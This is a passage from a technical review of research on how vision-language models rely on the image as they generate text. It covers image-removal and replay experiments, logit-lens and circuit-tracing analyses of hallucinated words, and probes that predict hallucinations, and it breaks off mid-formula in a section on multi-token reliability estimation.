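The idea that a model depends less on the image as the text grows is older than this analysis. In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) credit it to M3ID, a method that Favero and colleagues published in 2024. M3ID compares predictions with and without the image, and strengthens the image's influence as the text gets longer.

To check the trend, Ren and colleagues ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on LLaVA-Bench, a set of 60 varied questions about 24 images. At each of the first 13 output tokens, they computed the mean KL divergence between predictions with and without the image. It was 1.36 at the first token, then 0.53, 0.97, 0.50, 0.57 and 0.76. From the ninth token on, it stayed between 0.36 and 0.47. The divergence declines overall, from an average of 0.78 over the first six tokens to 0.47 over the last six, but not steadily. Ren and colleagues suggest that many of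 the tokens do not refer to objects. That fits the fruit task, where attention to the image peaked at the fruit name.

Thirteen tokens is also about one clause, so these values are weak evidence about reasoning that runs to hundreds of tokens. They don't show that hallucination increases with position, because the team used the divergence as a stand-in for hallucination instead of counting errors by position. The team chose this stand-in because, in a separate test on yes/no questions about objects, the divergence averaged 1.20 for correct answers and 0.46 for hallucinated ones.

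Ren and colleagues justify the measure by equating the average KL divergence with the mutual information between image and answer, the amount that one reveals about the other. This holds only if the prediction without an image equals the average of the predictions over all possible images. Write $p_v$ for the prediction with image $v$, $\bar p$ for that average and $p_u$ for the text-only prediction. Then

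$$\mathbb{E}_v\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_v \,\|\, p_u)\big] = I + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p \,\|\, p_u)$$

where $I$ is the mutual information. The extra term grows if the model behaves oddly without an image, for example by writing that it cannot see one. The text-only comparison can therefore overstate visual dependence, and a blank image has the same problem. Shuffled patches at least keep the colours and textures of a real photograph.

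### Removing the image partway through

To see whether the final answer would change, researchers remove the image at some point and let the model continue on its own.

Sun, Sun and colleagues (March 2025) tested this in *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, using QVQ-72B-Preview, a reasoning-trained model, on the mathematics benchmark MathVista. They first discarded the 30.9% of questions the model could answer from the text alone. Then they divided each reasoning text into eight equal stages and cut it off at one of them. The model received the question and the text up to the cut, without the image, and finished the problem.

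Accuracy was 43.1% when the model had the image throughout. Removing the image halfway through lowered accuracy by only 2.2 points, to 40.9%, while removing it early lowered it by about 20 points. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model relies too heavily on its own text in the later stages. The results do show that the second half of the reasoning hardly needs the image. Whether the model uses the image too little at that stage depends on what the first half contains, since a solver who has copied every length and angle from a diagram can finish the problem without looking at it again.

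In November 2026, Sammani and Deligiannis ran a much broader test in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*. They used eight models with 2 to 38 billion parameters, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL-3.5 and Molmo2 families, and prompted them to reason briefly before answering. After 50, 100, 200 or 300 output tokens, they deleted the keys and values of all visual tokens from the cache at every layer. The table gives the accuracy loss in percentage points, averaged over the eight models.

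| Benchmark | Removed at step 50 | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogicVista (visual logic) | 12.3 | 6.4 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| WeMath (mathematics) | 6.7 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| MMStar (mixed perception and reasoning) | 3.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| HallusionBench (illusions, yes/no) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Model size has no consistent effect. In the Qwen3-VL family, removing the image at step 50 lowered the LogicVista score by 9.6 points for the 2-billion-parameter model and 23.7 for the 32-billion-parameter model, but on WeMath the loss shrank from 8.8 points to 6.7 as model size increased. The loss on LogicVista grew with size largely because the bigger models scored higher when the image was kept, whereas all four models scored between 24% and 34% after it was removed.

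The small losses at later steps are limited evidence that the model no longer needs the image, because many answers end before the removal happens. Qwen3-VL-4B wrote only 109 tokens on average on HallusionBench, so deleting the image at step 200 could not affect most of its answers. Sammani and Deligiannis report the average share of the prompt that each removal eliminated, counting runs that ended too early or became longer than the original as zero. On HallusionBench this share was 48–66% at step 50 but at most 4.8% at step 200. For InternVL-3.5-8B it was zero at step 200, and accuracy was identical to that without removal, so the removal probably never took place.

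An average over all runs also understates the loss among those that lost the image. If only a fifth of runs reach step 200, an overall loss of one point means a five-point loss among that fifth. Sammani and Deligiannis recommend step 200 as the best general trade-off between accuracy and memory, but Qwen3-VL-32B still lost 5.6 points on LogicVista at that step and 4.0 at step 300, so at least some of its long answers still depended directly on the visual tokens.

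The results are more informative where the removal affected many runs but lowered accuracy only slightly. At step 50 on HallusionBench, most runs lost the image, but accuracy fell by less than a point. On LogicVista at step 100, InternVL-3.5-8B lost only 1.8 points, although the removal cut its prompt by 49% on average. Qwen3-VL-32B lost 16.1 points in the same test. The step at which a model stops needing the image evidently varies between models as well as tasks.

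For video, Sammani and Deligiannis report that removal at step 50 does not lower accuracy. On MVBench, this is true of the Qwen3-VL models with 2 and 8 billion parameters, but the 4-billion model lost 4.0 points and the 32-billion model lost 5.5. The MVBench scores are all multiples of half a point, which suggests a sample of 200 questions, so these losses would amount to 8 and 11 questions.

### What each method leaves in place

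Removing the image does not remove everything the model has taken from it, and the methods differ in what they leave behind:

| Method | Words already written | Hidden states of those words | Image for later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay by Jiang and colleagues | kept | recomputed with the altered image | altered |
| Cut by Sun and colleagues | kept | recomputed without the image | none |
| Deletion by Sammani and Deligiannis | kept | kept | none |

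In the deletion experiment, the hidden states of earlier words still contain whatever they absorbed from the image, as do those of the question if it follows the image in the prompt. The experiment therefore tests whether later steps need direct access to the visual tokens, much like lazy blocking in the fruit task. Deletion is more severe than lazy blocking because only the words remain. Accuracy still fell by just 2.2 points, which suggests that QVQ has put nearly everything it needs into words by the middle of a mathematics problem.

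### Blocking some of the layers

Other researchers keep the image throughout the answer but block access to it in some of the network's layers. Saporita, Pipoli and colleagues (2026), in *FG-TRACER*, did this for free-form answers by LLaVA-1.5-13B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They blocked attention from one group of tokens to another in a window of nine layers, moved the window through the network, and recorded how the probability of the original answer changed.

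Long answers complicate this measurement. If blocking lowers the probability of each of 125 tokens by 5%, the probability of the whole answer falls by 99.8%. Saporita and colleagues therefore take the $L$-th root, where $L$ is the number of tokens. With $p$ for the answer's probability before blocking and $\hat p$ for its probability afterwards, the change in percent is

$$\Delta = 100 \cdot \frac{\hat p^{1/L} - p^{1/L}}{p^{1/L}}$$

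In the example this gives −5%, the typical change per token. Unlike the Jensen-Shannon divergence, it has a sign, so it shows whether the image made the original answer more or less likely. But it can hide a large change in a single word. If one token out of 125 loses 99% of its probability and the others lose nothing, the formula gives only −3.6%. A long answer can therefore depend completely on the image at one word and still show a small average effect, so the team also analysed individual words.

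In captions, the models kept relying directly on the image. In step-by-step answers to questions about charts, visual information contributed throughout the reasoning, while the final answer came mainly from the text before it. Words for spatial, temporal or procedural relations depended on the image, but articles, pronouns and prepositions hardly did. A word can depend strongly on the image without describing anything in it, as "final" did in "final answer". Perhaps the image affects whether the model continues to reason or concludes at that point.

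The team's main analysis covers only questions that the models answered correctly, so it shows where image content flows in those cases but can't show whether a break in that flow causes errors.

Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (April 2026), in *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, removed the visual tokens from all layers above a chosen depth. The image was still available in the lower layers at every decoding step. One-token answers to multiple-choice questions held up when the cut was fairly early, but captions required the visual tokens through much deeper layers. When the cut was low in the network, the models answered less accurately after writing out a summary, a caption and an argument than when they answered in a single token. Ghosh and colleagues explain that a single answer requires the image only once, whereas a longer text requires it repeatedly.

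The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between tasks, because a model can guess the right multiple-choice answer without using the image but can't do the same for a caption. The team also scored captions by their similarity to the intact model's captions, so an accurate but different caption would score lower.

Sammani and Deligiannis also removed the visual tokens from only the later layers. Removing them from the last five layers changed accuracy little in most models. For Qwen3-VL-8B, removing them from the last 15 of 36 layers lowered WeMath accuracy from 72.3% to 52.1%, whereas removing them from every layer once 50 tokens had been generated lowered it only to 64.6%. So the middle layers do depend on the image, but much of that dependence is in the prefill and the first 50 steps.

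### Putting the image back

If a model does worse because it has stopped using the image, showing it the image again should help. Tian, Zou and colleagues tested this in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (September 2025) with three reasoning-trained models of about 7 billion parameters. They first interrupted the models' reasoning at various points and made them answer. Accuracy rose with the early reasoning, then levelled off. On MMStar and HallusionBench, which require close attention to the image, it ended more than two points below its peak.

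They then tried two remedies, each at four points spread through the reasoning. Visual replay inserts the image again and is unrelated to replaying a finished text. A focus prompt inserts only a sentence such as "I need to see the image". Both sharply increased attention to the image. On average, visual replay scored about 1.5 points higher than ordinary reasoning, and focus prompts helped less. For two of the models, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1, the gains calculated from the published scores on four benchmarks are 1.5 and 1.3 points for visual replay and 0.6 points each for focus prompts. However, some of the scores for ordinary reasoning may come from other papers with different test settings.

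Tian and colleagues conclude that visual forgetting is the fundamental cause of the lost accuracy, but a gain of 1.5 points is weak evidence for such a strong claim. Visual replay could also help a model that has no visual forgetting, because it inserts a second copy of the visual tokens in the middle of the reasoning, where they can attend to the question and everything written since. The original tokens come before the question and cannot attend to it, so the second copy gives the model new visual features that may suit the problem better.

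Focus prompts avoid this problem because they add no visual tokens. Their 0.6-point gain suggests that some useful information was still available in the original image, but it is too small to be strong evidence. A sentence about looking again may also help by making the model recheck its work.

A test by Jiang and colleagues shows why such insertions need controls. They inserted visual content at different points in a fixed reasoning text and measured the log probability of the correct answer. On V\*Bench, inserting the correct image region later rather than earlier raised this by 0.18. But the correct region had no detectable advantage over a randomly chosen wrong region (a difference of −0.01, with a confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.05). On CV-Bench-3D, a set of questions about depth and distance, the correct scene beat a matched wrong one by 0.23 but did no better than a shuffled version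 of itself. Inserting visual tokens may therefore change a prediction even when their content is of no use.

### Forgetting or transfer

The evidence so far allows two readings. One is visual forgetting:

1. Later words depend less on the image than earlier words do.
2. Later steps still need visual details that the text and its hidden states do not supply.
3. The model fails to retrieve those details, although the image is still there.
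4. Accuracy therefore suffers as the reasoning gets longer.

The other reading, transfer, begins from the same observation:

1. Later words depend less on the image than earlier words do.
2. Earlier steps have already put the necessary details into words, or into the cached states of the text.
3. Later steps read the details from there.
4. The decline in visual dependence therefore does no harm.

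The flip rates give the shared premise good support. The falling share of attention on the image is also compatible with it, though dilution alone would produce some of that fall. The removal experiments can't decide between the two readings, although Sun and colleagues see them as evidence for forgetting. Deleting the image would not hurt performance if the model ignores it or has already extracted what it needs. A large loss, like that of Qwen3-VL-32B on LogicVista, counts against both readings because it means the model was still reading the image and still needed to.

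The remaining premises for transfer have better support, at least in mathematics and chart questions. QVQ lost only 2.2 points of accuracy when it had to finish the second half of its reasoning without the image, and Saporita and colleagues traced final answers mainly to the preceding text. Captions are different because the model needs information from the image to describe each new object, and earlier sentences are unlikely to contain it.

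The evidence for forgetting is that accuracy drops late in the reasoning and that visual replay helps. Tian and colleagues also had GPT-5 classify Vision-R1's wrong answers, and it labelled 55% as failures of perception and 33% as failures of logic. For most of the perception errors, Vision-R1 had given the right answer at some earlier stopping point. Tian and colleagues call this a loose measure, since a model with several chances to answer a yes/no question will often be right at least once by luck.

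Transfer can also go wrong in a way that looks like forgetting. Suppose the model misreads a bar in a chart as 40 instead of 46 and writes the number down. Every later step then uses 40, so visual dependence is low and the final answer is wrong. A grader would call this a perception error, and visual replay might correct it. The error comes from the initial misreading, which later steps reused without checking it against the image, rather than from forgetting.

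### Results that would separate them

The most direct test is to keep the image available and ask, after varying amounts of text, about a visual detail that the text neither mentions nor implies. Accuracy should fall as the text gets longer if the model is forgetting the image, but it could stay level under transfer, because the model can still read the image when it has a reason to. Some runs should replace the reasoning with unrelated filler of the same length, to separate the effect of length from that of the reasoning.

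Tian and colleagues' training method provides most of what is needed to test whether a model's ability to read the image really declines during reasoning. GPT-5 writes true and false claims about an image without seeing the question, and the model judges them at random points in its reasoning. The method rewards correct judgements, especially late ones. The test would plot the accuracy of these judgements by position in a model without this training, using only claims that the text has not already settled.

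A second experiment would test whether the image information that later steps use is in the generated words or only in their hidden states. On the same runs and at the same step, researchers could either delete the visual tokens from the cache or recompute the hidden states of the existing text without the image. If accuracy holds up in both cases, the words are enough. If it holds up only after the deletion, the hidden states contain something that the words do not. Current results can't answer this, because Sun and colleagues used different models and benchmarks from Sammani and Deligiannis.

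Visual replay needs two controls: an unrelated image with the same number of tokens, and a short written statement of the relevant detail. If only the right image helps, and only where the text lacks the detail, the results support the explanation that the model forgot the image. If the text contains a misreading and the written statement helps as much as the image, the error came from what the model had copied into the text. Swapping the image just after a model writes that it will look again tests only whether it does look again.

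## Intermediate predictions between the layers

Researchers can also track how a single prediction forms inside the network by turning the hidden states of earlier layers into word rankings. The usual tool is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It applies the model's output layer directly to an earlier layer's hidden state. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this shows what the model would predict if it stopped computing at that layer.

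### A ranking at every layer and step

Let $h_t^{(l)}$ be the hidden state after layer $l$ at the position that predicts token $t$, and let $W_U$ be the output matrix. The lens computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The rank of a word $w$ is its place in the order of scores:

$$z_t^{(l)} = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\big(h_t^{(l)}\big), \qquad R_t^{(l)}(w) = 1 + \big|\{u : z_t^{(l)}[u] > z_t^{(l)}[w]\}\big|$$

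The word with the highest score has rank 1. At the last layer, these scores are the model's actual output. It is plausible to read earlier layers the same way because each layer adds to the hidden state, so an earlier state is a partial sum of the terms that make up the final one.

Repeating this at every decoding step produces a grid. For a model with 32 layers and a description of 100 tokens, it contains 3,200 rankings of the whole vocabulary. A column of the grid follows a layer path, and a row is a generation trajectory. Here are made-up ranks for the word "bus" while a model writes "A red bus":

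| | Step 1 (writes "A") | Step 2 (writes "red") | Step 3 (writes "bus") | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 | 9,000 | 7,500 | 2,100 | 6,200 |
| Layer 24 | 400 | 60 | 3 | 154 |
| Layer 32 | 2,500 | 12 | 1 | 838 |

Averaging over steps can make a correct change look like a decline. The average for "bus" is best at layer 24 and then worsens, yet the last layer ranks "bus" first at the one step where it belongs and lowers it at step 1, where the sentence needs an article.

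### Visible words that the model never writes

In *The Hidden Life of Tokens*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) built such grids for 500 photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset. LLaVA-1.5 described each photograph, and GPT-4o then listed three kinds of words: correct words in the description, hallucinated words in the description, and words for visible things it left out. The team tracked the rank of each word's first token. To follow ranks over time, they divided each description into three equal stretches and averaged over the last five layers only, because the output layer is less suited to hidden states from earlier layers.

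They report three patterns. Over the course of a description, words that fit the image fall in rank while hallucinated words rise. Words with visual content rank highest just before the last layer, which favours words such as "a" and "this". Words for things that are visible but not mentioned stay at around rank 5,000 in a vocabulary of 32,000. The ranks in Shikra, another vision-language model, changed similarly over time and across layers.

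The change over time is partly built into the measure. A word that the model writes has to rank near the top at the step where it appears, and Zohrabi and colleagues found that real objects tend to come early in a description and hallucinated ones late. The average rank of real objects will therefore tend to worsen and that of hallucinated objects to improve, even if the image matters just as much at the end. Words that the model never wrote avoid this problem, but they can also lose rank without the image mattering less, because a closing remark about the mood of a scene names few objects.

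The peak before the last layer may reflect the same effect as in the bus example, because the team averaged the ranks over all steps, and many steps call for a function word. One of their experiments suggests that this peak does not reliably indicate what is in the picture. They mixed predictions from earlier layers into the final output and counted the captions that mentioned an object not in the picture. When they used only the penultimate layer, raising its weight from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the share of such captions from 48.2% to 62.0%. Averaging over five layers at a weight of 0.3 gave 42.8%.

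The full method also adds a vector to the hidden states at every step, equal to the difference between the model's states with and without the image. Together with the mixing, this reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5 captions with a hallucinated object from 46.4% to 20.4%, and words for visible things the captions had not mentioned rose in rank. This is good evidence that strengthening image content reduces hallucination, but weaker evidence that the model had been losing that content, since the extra vector might help even if it had not.

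Rank 5,000 is better than the average of about 16,000 for a random token, but common nouns will outrank a random token whatever the picture shows. Cho and Kim (2025) used a more specific measure in *Revisit What You See*. They found 190 steps at which Qwen2.5-VL-7B named an object that was not in the photograph, and checked the final-layer ranking at each one. At 63.2% of these steps, the name of an object in the photograph ranked in the top 50 of about 152,000 candidates, and at 95.8% it ranked in the top 500.

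They then replayed the captions without the image. The table gives the average score of the highest-scoring object name of each kind.

| | Real objects | Hallucinated objects | Lead of real objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps, with image | 24.49 | 20.24 | 4.25 |
| All steps, without image | 21.83 | 22.66 | −0.83 |
| Hallucinated steps, with image | 32.00 | 36.44 | −4.44 |
| Hallucinated steps, without image | 30.26 | 35.23 | −4.97 |

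Over all steps, the image raised the scores of real objects relative to those of hallucinated ones by about 5 points, but by only 0.5 at the hallucinated steps. Selection explains some of this difference, because these steps are by definition ones where the model chose a wrong object with the image present. Still, the real objects kept most of their score without the image. Their high rank at these steps therefore depends a good deal on the caption so far and on which objects usually appear together, and does not by itself show that the model had recognised them.

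### When "red" overtakes "black"

*Revealing Perception and Generation Dynamics in LVLMs* (Lyu, Cheng and colleagues, December 2025) tracks how the prediction of a single word changes from layer to layer. In its main example, the picture shows a black apple and the model describes it as red. The early layers rank unrelated words first, and then colour words begin to appear. From about layer 17, "black" ranks first, and attention to the image is concentrated on the apple at the same depth. "Red" overtakes "black" only in the last two layers.

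To find out where "red" came from, the team applied the lens separately to the attention and MLP outputs at each layer. They treat the attention output as visual perception and the MLP output as stored knowledge. "Red" was not the top word in either output at any layer, but it was repeatedly among the next most likely words. The team concludes that hallucinated words end up being generated because this weak support accumulates.

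Addition alone can produce this pattern, as these made-up contributions from three updates show:

| | black | red | the | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle update | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| First late update | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Second late update | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

"Red" never gets the highest score in any single update, and "black" still leads by 6 to 5 after the second, but "red" has the highest total at the end. A correct word could win in the same way, so linking this pattern to hallucination would require showing that it is rarer among correct words.

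The labels for the two contributions are also too simple. Attention carries information from earlier text as well as from the image, and the MLP works on what attention brings in, including image content. The top-ranked word in an MLP output may therefore have come from the image.

Lyu and colleagues turned their observation into a rule. If a generated word never ranked first in any attention or MLP output, the rule replaces it with the word that ranked first most often across the layers. In LLaVA-1.5 captions of up to 128 tokens, the rule lowered the share containing a hallucinated object from 55.1% to 33.6%. The captions still mentioned 69.9% of the real objects, against 70.6% before, so the rule seldom removed a correct object from a caption entirely. On yes/no questions about objects, it raised accuracy by less than a percentage point.

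The caption result is impressive, but some of the gain may come from correcting unlucky random draws rather than from the layers. The unmodified model in this comparison drew each word at random from its output probabilities. An unlikely word drawn this way will seldom have ranked first in any layer, so the rule also reverses such draws. In Li and colleagues' tests of LLaVA-1.5, switching from random draws to greedy decoding lowered the rate from 53.2% to 46.4%. Applying the rule to greedy captions would separate the two effects.

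### Tracing a word back to the image

A ranking shows that "black" leads at layer 17, but not which parts of the picture caused this. Circuit tracing tries to identify those parts. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, February 2026) introduced the method to vision-language models, and *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues, May 2026) extended it. Both teams worked on Google's Gemma-3-4B.

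The MLPs are the main obstacle, because each one mixes thousands of numbers in a way that is hard to take apart. A transcoder is a wider substitute that researchers train to turn the same input into nearly the same output, using only a few active units, or features, at a time:

$$f = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e)\big), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx W_d f + b_d$$

Damianos and colleagues gave each layer 40,960 features, of which at most 64 could be active at once. On average, their transcoders left 4.9% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained.

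With the transcoders in place, the tracing software holds the attention weights at the values they had in the run being studied. What remains is close to a chain of additions and multiplications, so the software can divide up the input to any feature or output word exactly. The contribution of an earlier feature $s$ to a later one $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the path between them. Starting from the score of a generated word, researchers follow the largest contributions backwards through the layers until they reach the visual tokens for particular regions of the picture.

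Unlike a ranking, a trace can be tested by removing the regions it identifies, which should make the word less likely. Damianos and colleagues used transcoder features to score image patches for nouns and adjectives in captions, then removed the ten highest-scoring patches. In their examples, the word's probability fell further than when they chose patches with sparse autoencoders, which break down the MLP's output without modelling how the MLP computes it.

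A control experiment paired photographs with questions such as "What is 20 + 30?". Removing the top patches had almost no effect on the answer, but removing any other patches would probably have had no effect either, so this does not test whether the method picks the right ones. The traced graphs contained few connections from the image to the answer, which is more informative.

Yang and colleagues gave the model a picture of Mars and the text "This is the planet", then suppressed the features for Mars and switched on those they had found for Earth. The later features and the output changed to Earth. They also traced how the model processed a picture of a hand with six fingers, which it took to have five. Features for "hand" strongly activated those for "five", while visual features for "6" were weak. This suggests that the model made the error because its association between hands and five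 outweighed the visual evidence for six.

Because the attention weights are fixed, a trace cannot show why a head attended to the wrong place. Yang and colleagues also ran their interventions on a version of the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs, so the original might react differently. They relied on experts to group the features by hand. A single graph took 20 minutes on one H100 processor. At that rate, tracing every step of a 100-token description would take about 33 hours, so the method is better suited to explaining one suspicious word than to following a whole generation.

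Damianos and colleagues tested whether the shape of the graphs reveals hallucination. On 150 answers, a classifier that used five properties of the graph, such as how far back in the text the paths reach, had an AUROC of 0.68. They also found that only 4 of the 40,960 features responded to a single token, while about half responded to between 21 and 100. They take this as evidence that features do not have single meanings, but a feature with a single meaning, such as vehicles, would also respond to many different tokens.

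### What a ranking of words leaves out

The logit lens always returns words, whether or not the hidden state contains anything like a word. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), the top words in the early layers of text models were mostly outside the thousand most frequent tokens. The paper's most likely explanation is that most of the vocabulary lies outside that group, which suggests that the early rankings are close to arbitrary.

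A variant called the tuned lens gave mostly very common words for the same layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) introduced it to correct the logit lens's bias towards certain tokens. The tuned lens trains a small translation for each layer and applies it to the hidden state before the output matrix. However, a trained translation may learn to predict an answer that the model has not yet computed.

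What the logit lens can detect also depends on the model's design. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) identified layers that push the output towards what the image shows and others that push it towards what language makes likely. The logit lens confirmed this difference in four of five models but not in Llama-3.2-Vision, which brings in the image through separate attention layers. Direct interventions on Llama-3.2-Vision did support the distinction, so the lens missed something that affects the output.

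Researchers have studied the problem most closely by applying the lens to visual tokens. The hidden states of these tokens do not change during generation, so the results concern layer depth rather than generation time. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to judge whether the words each method returned fitted the image patch. Across 15 models, the logit lens produced fitting words for 24% of visual tokens. The paper's own method, which compares each visual token with the hidden states of words in about 3 million image captions, did so for 68%.

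Some of that gap may come from the captions, which contain many words for visible things and so make chance matches more likely. But Krojer and colleagues also found that visual tokens in the earliest layers most resembled text states from the middle layers, roughly layers 8 to 16. This suggests that the image enters the language model in a form that words reach only after several layers, so the output matrix is unsuited to reading it.

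Restricting the vocabulary also makes a large difference. When Cho and Kim read visual tokens at the last layer, the top-ranked word was a correct object name for only 2.03% of them. When they ranked only 176 object names, the figure rose to 40.44%. They also report that a correct name was in the top 30 of this short list for 89.24% of tokens, but this is less remarkable because, if 8 of the 176 names fit a picture, 30 names drawn at random will include at least one of them more than three quarters of the time.

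In *Beyond the Vocabulary*, Kitano, Nishida and colleagues (November 2026) analysed visual tokens without using words. They used independent component analysis, which looks for directions in a set of vectors that vary as independently of one another as possible. They applied it to the visual tokens of 740 photographs in Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, then examined the 100 tokens that scored highest on each direction. Some directions corresponded to an object, such as zebras or broccoli, others to a position, such as the upper left of the picture, and a few seemed to correspond to a colour.

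The position directions are the strongest evidence that a vocabulary reading misses content. No single word means "this patch is in the upper left", so a word ranking has no obvious way to show it. Chance similarities within one photograph can't explain these directions, because each photograph has only a few tokens in any one spot, so the top 100 must come from many photographs. In the deeper layers of Qwen3-VL, position directions became more common while object directions were relatively rare. Kitano and colleagues point out that the object information may have spread over several directions. They did not alter any of the directions, so their results show which information can be decoded, but not whether the model uses it.

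### From a high rank to "the model knew"

Lyu and colleagues report that late changes in the leading word are just as much a feature of correct outputs as of wrong ones. In one of their examples, the correct word "brick" replaces "side" near the end. A wrong output that follows a correct prediction in the middle layers is therefore not enough to show that late layers generally make predictions worse. Examining only the model's errors leaves out the cases where those layers correct a wrong prediction.

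Suppose the last two layers change the top word at 100 steps, correcting 70 wrong words and replacing 30 right words with wrong ones. A study of errors would find only the 30, but stopping the model two layers early would make it less accurate. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) counted both kinds of change in text models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In the later layers, corrections outnumbered new errors. The same count for vision-language models would show whether their late layers introduce more errors than they correct. The poor results from mixing in the penultimate layer suggest that they do not.

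Hindsight is also a problem, because the researcher searches dozens of layers for a word already known to be right. When only two answers are plausible, such as "yes" and "no", the right one will often rank above the other in at least one layer by chance. In a fair test, the researcher chooses the layer in advance and compares the right word with plausible wrong ones.

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues came closer to such a test in *Encoded but Unused* (October 2026). They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects. At the visual tokens covering the object, they measured the share of wrong values that ranked below the right one, comparing "yellow", for example, only with other colours. A small classifier combined these shares across all layers, and a second classifier checked for the object itself. Together, the classifiers judged the evidence to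 be present in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

The classifier can give false positives, so the team repeated the measurement after adding noise to the object and used the result to calculate lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. These bounds hold only if the classifier gives at least as many false positives on the noisy pictures as on clean ones where the evidence is missing. Objects with a typical colour could violate that assumption.

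They then increased the attention from the text to the object's region and checked which wrong answers became right. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the classifier had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports the idea that some errors come from a failure to use information the model has. But the intervention didn't correct about three quarters of the errors in which the model supposedly had the information. The two groups may also differ in other ways, since objects that are easy to detect may be easier to answer questions about once the model attends to them.

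## Probes that read hidden states across steps

The logit lens can return only words. To read another property from a hidden state, such as whether the answer is a hallucination, researchers train a probe, a small classifier with its own weights. The model itself stays frozen. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

$$\hat y = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ holds one weight for each number in it, and $b$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability.

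Miyazato, Kitada and Harada (2026) followed the usual training procedure in *EnsemHalDet*. They had three vision-language models answer 3,874 questions about images, and GPT-4o-mini marked each answer right or wrong against a reference. They saved the hidden states at every decoding step, averaged them over the answer, and fitted $w$ and $b$ on 80% of the answers. They used the remaining 20% to choose between layers and to test the result.

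A linear probe on Llama-3.2-11B has a weight for each of the 4,096 numbers in a hidden state, but the training set has only about 3,100 answers. With more weights than examples, the probe can usually fit even random labels perfectly, so testing on unseen answers is essential. When the team compressed the states to the directions in which they vary most before training the probe, the best single-layer AUROC rose from 0.755 to 0.857. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random wrong answer above a random right one. The states and labels were the same both times, so a low score may reflect a poor probe instead of missing information.

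Information is decodable if a probe can read it from states outside its training set, even if the model doesn't use it. The probe may also be reading something other than what its label names, such as a type of question that often goes with errors. Veikherman and colleagues allowed for this risk when they estimated that at least 77.5% of LLaVA's errors involve unused visual evidence. This lower bound is $1 - q/q_-$, where $q$ is the share of errors in which their probe finds no evidence, and $q_-$ is that share after they add noise to the object. With $q$ at 15.6%, $q_-$ must be about 69%, so the probe still detected evidence in roughly three out of ten noisy pictures. Either the noise left some evidence visible or the probe was relying on other cues.

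### Before the first token

In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe can predict a hallucination before the model has written anything. They collected 10,000 questions from six benchmarks and had eight models answer them. GPT-4 labelled the answers and agreed with human annotators on 97% of a sample of 200. Each probe was a small nonlinear neural network that read one of three inputs: the average output of the image encoder, the hidden state at the last visual token, or the hidden state at the last token of the question. The table gives the AUROC for four of the models.

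| Model | Image encoder | Last visual token, final layer | Last question token, earliest layer | Last question token, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.674 | 0.596 | 0.717 | 0.935 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.787 | 0.668 | 0.861 | 0.915 |
| LLaVA-Next-8B | 0.611 | 0.627 | 0.500 | 0.903 |
| FastVLM-7B | 0.683 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 0.614 |

The last question token gave the best results in seven of the eight models, with scores of up to about 0.93 for Gemma-3, Phi-4-VL and Molmo. The exception was FastVLM, whose best score of 0.709 came from a visual token in a middle layer.

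These scores are high, but 65.7% of the questions had a yes/no answer. The model produces such an answer directly from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, so a probe on the final layer can read which answer is coming. If a model errs mostly by saying "yes", knowing the answer already helps to predict errors. Predicting an error in this way is different from forecasting a mistake 50 words into a description.

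Some of the signal also seems to come from the kind of question. A probe on the image encoder's output predicted Qwen2.5-VL's errors with an AUROC of 0.787, even though the encoder never receives the question. That probe has no information about the question, so it must be relying on the fact that some kinds of picture come with harder questions. The six benchmarks include ordinary photographs, mathematical diagrams and questions written to mislead, and error rates ranged from 6% to 47% between subject areas. Differences between subject areas can't fully explain the results, because the probes averaged 0.863 within attribute recognition and 0.859 within visual understanding, close to their overall average of 0.873. A classifier trained on the question text alone would show how much of the score requires the model's hidden states.

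Small differences between layers mean little in these results because Qwen2.5-VL got only about 6% of the questions wrong, which leaves around 115 wrong answers in a validation set of 2,000.

### Reading the first ten tokens

A probe applied before the answer cannot use what the model then writes. *Diverging Towards Hallucination* (Zollicoffer, Vu and Bhattarai, 2025) introduced multi-token reliability estimation (MTRE), which combines readings from the first ten output tokens. MTRE reads the scores for all words in the vocabulary instead of the hidden states. The model computes those scores from the final hidden state, so they contain no information that the state lacks.

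For each token, a small network estimates the probability $p_t$ that the response is truthful. MTRE then adds up the log odds over the first $k$ tokens:

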